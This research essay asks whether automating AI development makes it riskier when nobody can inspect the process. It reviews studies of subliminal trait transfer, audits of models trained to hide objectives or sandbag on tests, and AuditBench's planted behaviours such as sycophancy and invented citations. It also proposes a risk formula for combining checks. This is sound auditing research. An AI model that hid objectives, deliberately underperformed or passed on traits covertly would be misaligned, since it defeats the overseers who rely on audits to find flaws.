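In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) show that training data can pass a trait from one model to another even when a person reading every line would find nothing about that trait. They instructed a model to love owls and had it generate sequences of numbers. They removed anything that broke the required format, then fine-tuned a copy of the original model on the numbers alone. Asked for its favourite animal, the copy said "owl" over 60 per cent of the time, up from 12 per cent. A copy trained on numbers from a model that had become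 misaligned likewise gave harmful answers.

The effect mostly disappeared when the two models had different origins. Cloud and colleagues proved a result that helps explain this. If two networks start from the same weights, a small enough step of training one on the other's outputs can't move it away from the other, whatever the outputs are about. A successor trained from new random weights would probably escape this effect, but one built by further training an existing model might not. Anthropic raises the general worry that rare misalignment in today's models could compound as models build their successors, "growing more frequent but less understood".

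People can study A before A builds B, but 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* observes that faster development leaves less time for this with each round. Anthropic has begun to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model in research on more capable ones, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants Congress to require 60 to 90 days. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports his reason, that people need time to study a model before it helps build the next. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic can check whether it keeps to its 14-day rule, or where it draws the line between capability research and the safety research it exempts. Even 90 days is short compared with the years interpretability researchers have already spent on language models, though it may be long enough to catch specific faults.

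### How AI could make development clearer

AI systems might also document the making of networks better than people do. Agents work by writing text and issuing commands, so a platform can record nearly everything they do. Durán thought documentation could never be complete because it leaves out small disagreements and unspoken habits, but agents have to settle in writing much of what human colleagues settle in informal conversation.

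Developers can also repeat an AI agent's decision, which they can't do with a human developer, who would remember the first occasion. Suppose an agent chose dataset P over dataset Q and gave its lower price as the reason. If the company has kept the agent's weights and everything in its context, it can run the choice 100 times with the prices swapped. If the agent still picks P in 95 of them, price wasn't the reason. This test doesn't rely on the agent's explanation, so it works even when that explanation is wrong or deceptive, as long as the agent behaves in the test as it did originally. It identifies which considerations made a difference, but not how the agent weighed them.

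AI could also make formal proof practical. In 2009 a team proved that seL4, the core of an operating system, does what its specification requires. The program has about 8,700 lines of C code, and the proof took about 20 person-years and 200,000 lines. Hardly anyone could put that much work into verifying training code. But AI systems now write long proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. thezvi reports in *AI #196* that Anthropic used Claude to cut one such proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. If that is accurate, AI can shorten proofs as well as write them. A proof that training code implements gradient descent correctly would give people better grounds for trusting that code than they have for trusting most human-written code, even if they had never read it.

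AI systems can also explain code. Anthropic finds that understanding how an existing system works is one of nine kinds of work people use its coding agent for. In one case the company describes, a routine upgrade began to crash tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the computers and a little text, and in about two hours it traced the crashes to an obscure debugging setting, which would normally have taken two or three days. Anthropic's staff also use Claude for long-postponed cleanup of code, and programs become hard to follow without such cleanup. This is some evidence against Naur, who thought that nobody could recover a program's theory from its text and documentation. But Naur was interested in what people understand, and after a quick repair the engineer may know only which setting to avoid.

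The next table applies this to the left-hand column of the grid and to the two matters the grid leaves out. The last column assumes that developers use all these methods and that someone reads the results.

| | People do the developing | AI does most of it | AI does most of it, with these methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Functional** | Open | Open if the learning rule is readable code; mostly opaque if it is a network | The same, unless developers insist on readable rules |
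| **Structural** | Largely open | Opaque wherever nobody has read the code | Largely open, and better proven than before |
| **Run** | Recordable, but mostly not understood | Recordable, but people see a tiny share | Fully recorded and searchable, but mostly not understood |
| **Reasons** | Partly known to the people who chose | May be known to nobody | Testable, where people have the concepts |
| **Concealment** | By people | By people or AI systems | Harder for AI systems, no harder for companies |

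The structural cell gains the most and could end up clearer than when people wrote everything. The functional cell depends on a decision that developers are free to make. The run cell becomes a better record, so people could answer a specific question about it much faster, but most of what happened in training would remain as hard to explain as it is now.

How much to trust the last column depends partly on who does the checking. If copies of one model write the code, review it and explain it, a fault they share could get past all of them. Using another company's model as the reviewer helps somewhat. Lean helps more, because the part of it that checks proofs is small enough for a person to read, so nobody has to trust the AI system that wrote the proof. But Lean can check only claims that someone has stated with mathematical precision, such as "this code computes the gradient", which rules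 out claims like "this training data will make the model honest".

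## Whether an opaque process adds risk when the network is opaque already

As AI systems take over more of AI development, people may lose track of why a network has the data, code and settings it has. One could reply that this may make little difference, since nobody could explain how a large network worked even when people did all the developing. On this view, what matters is whether the network is any good, and people can find that out by examining it.

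### Where an idea comes from

Philosophers of science have long held a similar view about ideas. In 1938 Hans Reichenbach distinguished the context of discovery, meaning how someone arrives at a hypothesis, from the context of justification, meaning the reasons for accepting it. A chemist may think of a hypothesis in a dream, but her colleagues will still judge it by her experiments.

Duede (2022), in *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery*, uses this distinction to explain how scientists make sound discoveries with networks nobody understands. One of his examples comes from the mathematics of knots. Mathematicians describe knots by geometric quantities and by algebraic ones, and some suspected a connection between the two without being able to say what it was. In 2021 a team trained a network to predict an algebraic quantity, the signature, from the geometric ones. It was right about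 78 per cent of the time, against 25 per cent for guessing. The team then measured which inputs affected the predictions most, and three stood out. From these they defined a new quantity, the slope, and guessed how it was related to the signature. They found knots that broke the guess, corrected it, and proved that for every hyperbolic knot $K$ (hyperbolic knots are a large and well-studied class)

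$$|2\sigma(K) - \text{slope}(K)| \le c \,\text{vol}(K)\,\text{inj}(K)^{-3}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the signature, $\text{vol}$ and $\text{inj}$ are two other geometric quantities, and $c$ is a fixed number. Twice the signature can therefore be far from the slope only if $\text{vol}$ is large or $\text{inj}$ is small. Someone checking the proof doesn't need to know why the network predicted signatures so well, or even that a network was used.

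Duede's other example is about predicting where earthquake aftershocks happen. The best theory scored 0.583 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and a network scored 0.85. Geophysicists compared the network's predictions with known physical quantities and found that three quantities missing from the theory explained nearly all the variation in the predictions. The improved theory, which includes them, is credible because it fits basic physics and predicts aftershocks better, even if nobody shows that the network contains those quantities.

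Duede and Davey add cases where the network produces the result itself. A cap set is a set of points, each a list of the digits 0, 1 and 2, in which no three points add up to zero (in an arithmetic where 3 counts as 0). In 2023 a system that used a language model to write and improve programs found a cap set of 512 points for lists of eight digits, beating the previous record of 496. For any two points, only one third point would break the rule, so a checker has only 130,816 pairs to go through. Mathematicians confirmed the result without knowing how the language model came up with the program.

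Duede and Davey think people can also use a proof-checker such as Lean to confirm AI-written proofs that are too long for anyone to read, as long as they understand the checker. Someone who understands it could say at any moment what it is doing, for instance that it is on inference 15,435 and is testing whether that inference follows from earlier lines.

Duede writes about science, but his argument extends easily to AI development. On this view, an AI system that designs a network is working in the context of discovery, where people need not understand its methods. They would still have to justify relying on the network, but could do so by examining it.

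### A network has no proof-checker

This reply combines the claim that nobody understands the network anyway with the claim that people can judge it by examining it. These fit together badly because the less people understand a network, the less they can learn from looking inside it. People can still judge a network they don't understand if they have a good way to check its output, as mathematicians had for the cap set.

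There is rarely a transparent way to check a whole network. A table of four rows proves that the XOR network does what it should, but a large language model accepts far more inputs than anyone could test, and a claim such as "it will not do serious harm" is too vague for a proof-checker. Duede and Davey leave open whether transparent checkers could exist for scientific claims outside mathematics. Duede limits his argument to networks that guide people towards a finding. When the network's output is the finding, as with a predicted protein structure, he thinks opacity matters, and that good scores on unseen data usually fall short of what most sciences require. A network that a company is about to release to millions of users is more like the one that predicts protein structures than the one that gave a hint about knots.

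Duede and Davey also discuss the philosopher Tyler Burge's example of a mathematical genius whose explanations nobody can follow. If she has nearly always been right, people have some reason to believe her next claim, though Duede and Davey think this falls short of mathematical knowledge. A new network has no such record, so its users have only its test results and whatever they know about how similar networks turned out. To decide which networks count as similar, they need to know how developers made this one. Theoretical results in cryptography also suggest that inspection can't be guaranteed to find every behaviour deliberately planted in a network.

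Knowledge of training can also help people interpret what they see in the finished network. Naomi Saphra argues this in *Interpretability Creationism* (The Gradient, 2023), whose title refers to researchers who study only a network's final state and ignore how it developed. She writes that for centuries Europeans thought a nesting bird was honoured to find a cuckoo's egg and raised the chick out of hospitality. It's hard to see that the bird is being tricked without considering how the cuckoo evolved. Similarly, a researcher may mistake a neat pattern in a trained network for part of how the network works, when it is a leftover from early training or a side effect.

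Saphra nearly made such a mistake herself. Her co-authors had trained text classifiers many times from different random starts and found that the resulting networks fell into distinct clusters, which differed in how they handled new kinds of text. They suspected that some training runs had become trapped in one region of possible weights. But the networks in the worse cluster might have been moving towards the better one more slowly. The researchers couldn't tell which from the finished networks, so they examined versions saved during training. Networks near the centre of a cluster became more firmly part of it as training went on, although some others moved to the better cluster.

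Saphra doesn't claim that every question requires a history. People knew that eyes see and hearts pump blood long before Darwin, and claims about causes need experiments as well as observations of training. Her argument is about understanding networks, and a network can be safe even if researchers misread some of its parts. The argument bears on risk when developers rely on their interpretations of those parts, for example when they conclude that a network is honest because they have found a feature that looks like honesty. Versions of the network saved during training would help them test that conclusion. An AI system running the training could save those versions as easily as a person could, so developers could automate training and still follow Saphra's advice, as long as somebody looks at the saved versions.

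### What a second check is worth

An invented example shows how much a review of the process could add. Suppose a developer makes 1,000 networks, and 100 have a serious flaw, such as giving dangerous advice in rare situations. Inspecting the finished networks finds half of the flaws. Reviewing how the developer made them, by reading the code, searching the data and studying the training records, also finds half. Neither check rejects a sound network.

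With inspection alone, 950 networks pass and 50 of them are flawed, so a network that passes has a 5.3 per cent chance of being flawed. If the two checks make their mistakes independently, the review finds half of the flawed networks that inspection missed, leaving 25 among 925, or 2.7 per cent. If both checks miss the same flaws, the review finds nothing new and the risk stays at 5.3 per cent.

| Share of the flaws missed by inspection that the review finds | Flawed networks among those that pass | Remaining risk |
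|---|---|---|
| None | 50 of 950 | 5.3% |
| One in five | 40 of 940 | 4.3% |
| Half (independent mistakes) | 25 of 925 | 2.7% |
| All | 0 of 900 | 0% |

In general, if $p$ is the share of flawed networks, $m$ is the share of flaws that inspection misses, and $s$ is the share of those missed flaws that the review misses too, the remaining risk is

$$\frac{p\,m\,s}{1 - p + p\,m\,s}$$

The formula also shows that process opacity adds more risk when the network is harder to understand, unless inspection and review miss the same flaws. If interpretability research improved so much that inspection missed only one flaw in a hundred, the risk after inspection would be about 0.11 per cent, and an independent review would lower it to 0.06 per cent. Without that improvement, the review lowers the risk by 2.6 percentage points, about fifty times as much. If inspection found nothing at all, the review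 would lower the risk from 10 per cent to 5.3 per cent.

The example assumes that automation doesn't change the number of flawed networks, but it might. If AI developers made 50 flawed networks in 1,000, inspection alone would leave a risk of 2.6 per cent, slightly lower than the risk from human-made networks after both checks. An opaque process could therefore be the safer choice. But if AI developers made 200 flawed networks, the risk after inspection would be 11.1 per cent. A company could estimate the number of flawed networks from the flaws it found, but it would tend to undercount flaws that inspection misses, and without reviewing the process it would be unlikely to notice the error.

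The assumption that neither check raises false alarms is also unrealistic. If inspection wrongly flagged one sound network in five, it would flag 230 networks, only 50 of them flawed. A developer who knew how those networks were made might be able to tell which warnings to take seriously.

### What audits have found

The value of process knowledge therefore depends mostly on whether it reveals flaws that inspection misses. *AI Deception* (2025), a survey, divides the search for hidden objectives into analysis of the training data, tests that only query a model, and tests of its internal workings. It describes these approaches as complementary, and combining them as a largely unsolved problem.

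The best-known experiment is an audit that Marks and colleagues ran in 2025. They trained a language model to exploit known biases in reward models (the networks that score a model's answers during training) and not to reveal this objective. Four teams that didn't know the objective then investigated the model. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data found the objective. The fourth team, which could only send the model questions and read its answers, did not.

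*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind report, concludes that success in the experiment relied heavily on samples of the training data. This is the clearest evidence so far that knowing the process helps. It isn't conclusive, because the losing team lacked both the weights and the data, and no team had the weights without the data. The researchers had also trained the objective into the model, so the data contained traces of it.

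Data access doesn't guarantee success either. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, a follow-up from the same year, had AI agents repeat the audit with chat, data analysis and interpretability tools. A single agent succeeded 13 per cent of the time under realistic conditions, partly because it tended to fixate on its first hypotheses. Running many agents at once and pooling their findings raised the rate to 42 per cent. Four agents would have reached 43 per cent if their mistakes had been independent and someone could always recognise a right answer, so either the agents tended to go wrong in the same ways or the pooling lost some right answers.

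If copies of one AI model did both the inspection and the review, their shared blind spots would also make the example's two checks less independent.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) tested whether auditors who didn't know how models had been trained could tell which ones were hiding their abilities during tests. This behavior, called sandbagging, could lead evaluators to underestimate a dangerous model. One team prepared five models, of which two sandbagged and three were harmless. The auditing team spent up to 160 hours on them and classified only one correctly. They missed one of the two sandbagging models and accused all three harmless ones, which had odd but innocent habits such as overusing double negatives. After another 80 hours, in which they could also train the models further, they got two of the five right, slightly below the average of 2.5 expected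 from random guessing.

Taylor and colleagues warn that ten models, including five from a trial game, and a single team of auditors are too few to estimate how often such methods fail. The game was also harder than many real cases, because the people who made the models were trying to fool the auditors. A developer trying to do the same might also falsify the training records, so both checks could fail. Records are more useful when flaws arise by accident, or when an outsider can confirm that the records are genuine.

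The same experiment offers some support for the view that process knowledge adds little. Training a sandbagging model on one correct answer to a question from the relevant test brought out its full ability. The training sometimes improved models that weren't sandbagging too, so it was a poor way to detect sandbagging. But developers who only want an accurate measure of a model's abilities could use it without knowing whether the model was sandbagging or how it had learned to. Taylor and colleagues caution that the method might work less well on a model that had learned to sandbag on its own.

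The largest set of tests so far is in *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). The researchers made 56 models with hidden behaviours, using four training recipes for each of 14 behaviours, which included flattering users, inventing citations and secretly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests. An AI agent with no access to the training data questioned every model 16 times with each set of tools and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour.

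The agent's success depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the model. Averaged over all the tools, the agent was right 51.3 per cent of the time on the easiest models, which had learned from documents describing the behaviour. It was right 22.2 per cent of the time on the hardest, which had learned from example conversations and then had stronger training against confessing. No tool improved the agent's chances on the hardest models by more than 2.1 percentage points.

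An auditor who finds nothing therefore cannot tell how reassuring that is without knowing how the model was trained. If inspection in the earlier example caught 51.3 per cent of flaws, a network that passed would have a 5.1 per cent chance of being flawed. If it caught 22.2 per cent, the chance would be 8.0 per cent. Both figures are too optimistic, since an agent with ten guesses has an easier job than an auditor who must decide whether anything is wrong. Knowing how the model was trained would help even if the records contained no sign of a flaw.

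*AuditBench* also shows that auditors can sometimes recover part of a model's history from the model itself. One model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers and behaved normally with everyone else. The auditing agent rarely noticed this by chatting with it. When a tool made the model write the user's side of a conversation, the model often invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, because its training data was full of such users. The agent followed up on this and found the behaviour in 15 of 16 attempts with one version of the model and 14 of 16 with another. Sheshadri and colleagues also cite research in which an AI agent inferred the subject of a model's fine-tuning data by comparing the model's internal activity before and after fine-tuning.

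If methods like these improve, losing the records of a network's training will matter less. They work best when the training was narrow, and they may need the earlier version of the model for comparison, which is itself part of the model's history. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that behaviours that emerge more diffusely, without anyone planting them, could be harder to find than the ones they planted.

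### When the training data look harmless

Subliminal learning, in which harmless-looking data pass a trait from one model to another, is a difficult case for both checks. Reading the data does not protect against it, but knowing which model wrote the data and which model learned from them could.

Recent experiments confirm that lineage matters, although a different lineage gives less protection than it first seemed to. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), a Qwen model instructed to love cats wrote a million number sequences, and two models learned from them: another copy of that Qwen model and a Llama model, which belongs to a different family. The Qwen copy then named the cat as its favourite animal in 57 to 80 per cent of its answers, and the Llama model did so in only a few per cent.

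Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, tested small language models that differed in their starting weights, in the order of their training data, or in both. When teacher and student came from the same model, 97 per cent of the students acquired a stronger preference than any student in a comparison group, with a typical gain of 35 percentage points. When both the starting weights and the data order differed, 19 per cent did, with a typical gain of less than one point. The effect thus doesn't require shared starting weights, but they make it much stronger.

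That difference nearly disappeared when the students learned from the teacher's probabilities for each next word instead of from text it had written. With this method, the teacher's preference spread in 26 of 30 pairs of different models, and students from the teacher's own model had no consistent advantage. Tang and colleagues note that developers increasingly use this kind of training. A company that starts a successor from new random weights therefore can't assume the successor will be free of its teacher's habits.

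Tang and colleagues gave several teachers a fondness for bears by training them on documents that expressed it in different places or different words. Two teachers could be about equally fond of bears when tested and still pass on very different amounts of the preference, so a developer who knew only how a teacher behaved couldn't have predicted how much it would pass on. Tang and colleagues conclude that people have to look at the teacher's training data as well as its behaviour. Their experiments were mostly on models with 160 million weights, tiny by current standards, and on preferences for animals, trees and colours.

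Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) are more sceptical in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. LoRA is a popular way to fine-tune a model with less computation by training a small addition to its weights and leaving the original weights unchanged. They found that subliminal learning was weak when the addition was very small or very large, and that it vanished when they trained all the weights. Tang and colleagues got the effect when they trained all the weights of their small model, so LoRA can't be the whole explanation, but the effect may still be rare in ordinary practice.

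Nief and colleagues also found that the effect depends on the wording around a question. One student model mentioned wolves in 50 per cent of its answers when the test included the standing instructions used in its training, and in 13 per cent without them. The researchers take this as a sign that subliminal learning is fragile, but it is also a reason to worry about inspection. An auditor who left out those instructions would probably have concluded that nothing had been passed on. The training records would contain the exact wording to test with.

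Whether inspection or knowledge of the process catches an inherited trait depends partly on the trait, according to Madl (2026), in *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning*. In a small network that learned to recognise digits, he could predict before training how much a student would inherit. His measure, which he calls coverage, is

$$\text{coverage} = \cos(d_0, \hat{u}_T)$$

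where $d_0$ is the first change that the training data would make to the student's weights, and $\hat{u}_T$ is the direction in which the teacher's weights moved when the teacher was trained. It is 1 if the two point the same way and 0 if they are unrelated. Its rank correlation with the amount the student inherited was about 0.95. Anyone who wants to calculate it has to know the starting weights, the teacher and the training data, all of which belong to the process.

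The measure isn't a usable test for large language models, where Madl found two other patterns. In one experiment, he removed a company's name from everything the student was trained to predict. The student's probability of producing that name still rose to 0.40 on average, about 2,500 times its earlier level, because the preference had spread through related words. A reviewer couldn't have found the name by searching the training targets, but someone with the finished student and the model it started from could detect the change and largely reverse it.

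In the other experiment, the trait was sycophancy, a tendency to agree with users whether or not they are right. The student acquired about 63 per cent of the teacher's tendency, even though he had removed words of agreement and correction from the training signal. None of the four kinds of audit he tried detected the trait in either of two model families. He concludes that the best protection against such behaviour is to control where the training data and the teacher come from.

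Inspection found the flaw in the first of these cases, but only knowledge of the process could have warned of the one in the second. If that is typical, the two checks miss partly different flaws. The audits also suggest this, although none of these experiments measured the overlap directly. Losing knowledge of the process therefore probably adds risk. If the other numbers in the earlier table are about right, the amount is between its 5.3 and 2.7 per cent rows.

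### An experiment that would settle it

Researchers could measure the overlap with a larger version of these audits, using a few hundred networks, some flawed and some sound, and three groups of auditors. One group would get only the finished networks, another only the records of how they were made, and the third both. The most important result would be how many of the first group's missed flaws the second group found. If 100 networks were flawed and the first group missed 50, a second group that independently caught half of all flaws would find about 25 of those, give or take 3 or 4 by chance. A figure near zero would support the view that the process doesn't matter. The third group would show whether auditors can combine the two kinds of evidence, which the *AI Deception* survey considers an unsolved problem.

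Tests of auditors must include sound networks, because otherwise an auditor who suspects every network would look successful. Taylor and colleagues included some in their game, and Anthropic's blind test included two benign models alongside three trained to sabotage work.

To learn how much risk automation adds, researchers would need people to develop half of the networks and AI agents to develop the other half, with the same goals and budget. If auditors found as many flaws using the agents' logs as using the people's notes, losing the human developers' understanding would have made little difference to the audits, at least for flaws that leave a trace. The researchers could also count the flaws each kind of developer introduced.

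A small version of this experiment would take few resources, because Sheshadri and colleagues have released their 56 models together with the training data. Another team could let the same agent search the data and measure how much better it does. This alone would be too easy, because many of the models learned from documents that openly describe the behaviour, so a simple search might find it. The team would have to mix those documents with millions of ordinary ones, or use flaws that nobody had described anywhere.

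Flaws that nobody planted are the hardest to include, because the researchers need to know which networks have them. Emergent misalignment would be a good substitute, because researchers can now produce it on purpose. An auditor who found insecure code in the training data and had read about the effect would know to look for harmful answers on other subjects. Testing auditors who had never heard of the effect would be more informative, since the next such surprise will be new to everyone, but most people qualified to do the audit already know about it.
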